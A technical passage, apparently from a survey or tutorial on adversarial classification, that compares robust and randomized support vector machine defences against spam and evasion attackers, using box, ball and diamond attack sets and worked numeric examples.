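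A robust SVM can also limit the attack after the kernel has transformed the inputs. *A Robust Support Vector Machine Approach for Raman COVID-19 Data Classification* (2025) does this for noisy measurements of scattered light by surrounding each transformed point with a ball. For a linear boundary in the transformed space, the worst-case drop in score is the ball's radius times the length of the weight vector. The radius is hard to interpret, though. With the kernel above, the transformed distance between two inputs is √(2 − 2K_ij), which is always below √2, so a ball of radius √2 around any transformed point covers every possible input. The ball also contains points that correspond to no input, which makes the classifier more cautious than it needs to be.

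### Drawing a classifier at random

Attackers range from careless to determined, but an AD-SVM has only one setting at a time. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Zhou and Kantarcioglu for a learner who does not know which type of attacker to expect. The method trains one classifier for each type by solving a separate Stackelberg game. A second game, against all the types together, sets the probability of using each classifier. The system then draws a classifier at random with those probabilities for each prediction.

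Suppose filter A catches spam with added office words but misses misspellings, and filter B does the opposite. If a company always uses A, spammers misspell their words and their spam gets through. If it picks A or B with equal probability for each message, it stops half of the spam whichever disguise the spammers choose. The benefit disappears if one message can combine both disguises and pass both filters, and it is limited if spammers can send each message many times.

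Randomness has no advantage against attackers who do not react to the classifier. On Webspam, for example, choosing between the ordinary SVM and a restrained one by coin toss would only give the average of their accuracies, so for any fixed share of altered pages, one of the two alone does at least as well. Zhou and colleagues similarly acknowledge in their survey that when opponents play badly, a fixed choice that exploits their weaknesses can beat the random one.

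The second game is also hard to solve. Finding the best probabilities is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, although a mixed-integer program by Paruchuri and colleagues (2008) can solve such games. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* instead uses learning only to infer what attackers prefer. A later step makes the random decisions within operational limits, which could include the number of alarms that staff can check.

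### Boxes, balls and diamonds

Robust SVMs often use norm balls instead of the boxes in the 2012 models. A norm ball contains every position within a set distance of a training point, and its shape depends on how distance is measured. The table uses the earlier example of a malicious point at (8, 6) and a benign point at (2, 4), where the ordinary SVM has a weight ratio of 3:1 and a gap of 6.32. The attacker's limit is 2 in every row.

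| What the limit applies to | Shape | Drop in score | Weight ratio | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in each feature (ℓ∞) | Box | 2 × sum of absolute weights | feature 1 only | 4.00 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | Round ball | 2 × length of w | 3:1 | 4.32 |
| Total change over all features (ℓ1) | Diamond | 2 × largest absolute weight | 2:1 | 4.47 |

The box suits an attacker who can change everything at once, and the diamond suits an attacker who can change only a few words. The diamond has the same form as Li and Vorobeychik's cost budget when all changes cost the same.

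The round ball is harder to match to a real attacker. It treats 100 changes of 0.1 as no more difficult than a single change of 1. Su, Li and Cui (2022), in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*, give the shortest move that takes a point to a linear SVM's boundary:

r = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖².

For the spam message with a score of 2, this lowers "prize" by 0.64 and "click" by 0.32 and raises each office word by 0.16. The distance is only 0.8, but a spammer can't add 0.16 of a word. Adding four whole office words also brings the score to zero, at a distance of 2. A round ball makes more sense for measurement noise, which need not line up with individual features.

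Noise is also the purpose of the robust SVM in Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*. It surrounds each training point, benign or malicious, with a ball of radius ρ_i, so the hinge loss becomes

max(0, 1 − y_i w·x_i + ρ_i ‖w‖).

Nguyen and colleagues speed up training by identifying points whose entire balls lie on one side of the margin. These points can be removed without changing the solution.

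Since each point has its own radius, a designer could turn this into a model of evasion by setting ρ_i to zero for benign points. The designer would also need to restore b as a separate constant, because Nguyen and colleagues treat it as the weight of an extra feature, and the attacker could change that feature. Like the free-range SVM, this classifier collapses to a constant if the attack is too strong. With classes of equal size and one radius for all malicious points, this happens when the radius reaches the distance between the class averages, by the same argument as for the box.

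The recent box version in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* differs under strong attacks because it requires every attacked point to score at least 1 on the correct side. If the boxes of the two classes overlap, no boundary meets this requirement, so the training problem has no solution.

Some shapes of uncertainty set add little to an ordinary SVM. Balls around small word counts include negative counts, which cannot occur. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) avoids this with a set designed for positive values, and tests it on wine measurements using an SVM without the usual penalty on ‖w‖. As the set grew, test accuracy changed much as it does when C is reduced in an ordinary SVM. The set surrounds points in both classes, so the result does not show that reducing C would imitate an attack on malicious points alone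 equally well.

Another option is to limit the number of features an attacker can change, but not the size of each change. Astorino, Gaudioso and colleagues (2025), in *Difference of Convex programming in adversarial SVM*, simulate such attacks on ordinary SVMs. On sonar data with 60 features, the largest change averaged 1.43 times the point's largest value when the attacker could alter every feature, and 2.38 times when meant to alter only 30. Evasion would require larger changes than these, because the simulated attack only has to bring a point to the edge of the margin, where the SVM still classifies it correctly. Astorino and colleagues cite the AD-SVM paper but describe its attacks as poisoning, and they do not test its defence.

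Whatever the shape of the attack set, training against it accounts only for attacks on the training points. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) uses the training set alone to derive upper and lower bounds on the probability that an attacker can defeat a prediction for a new point. The analysis covers support vector regression, which predicts a band of values instead of a class. For a linear AD-SVM, a designer with spare data can estimate the corresponding probability by computing worst-case scores for malicious points kept out of training and finding the fraction that are negative.
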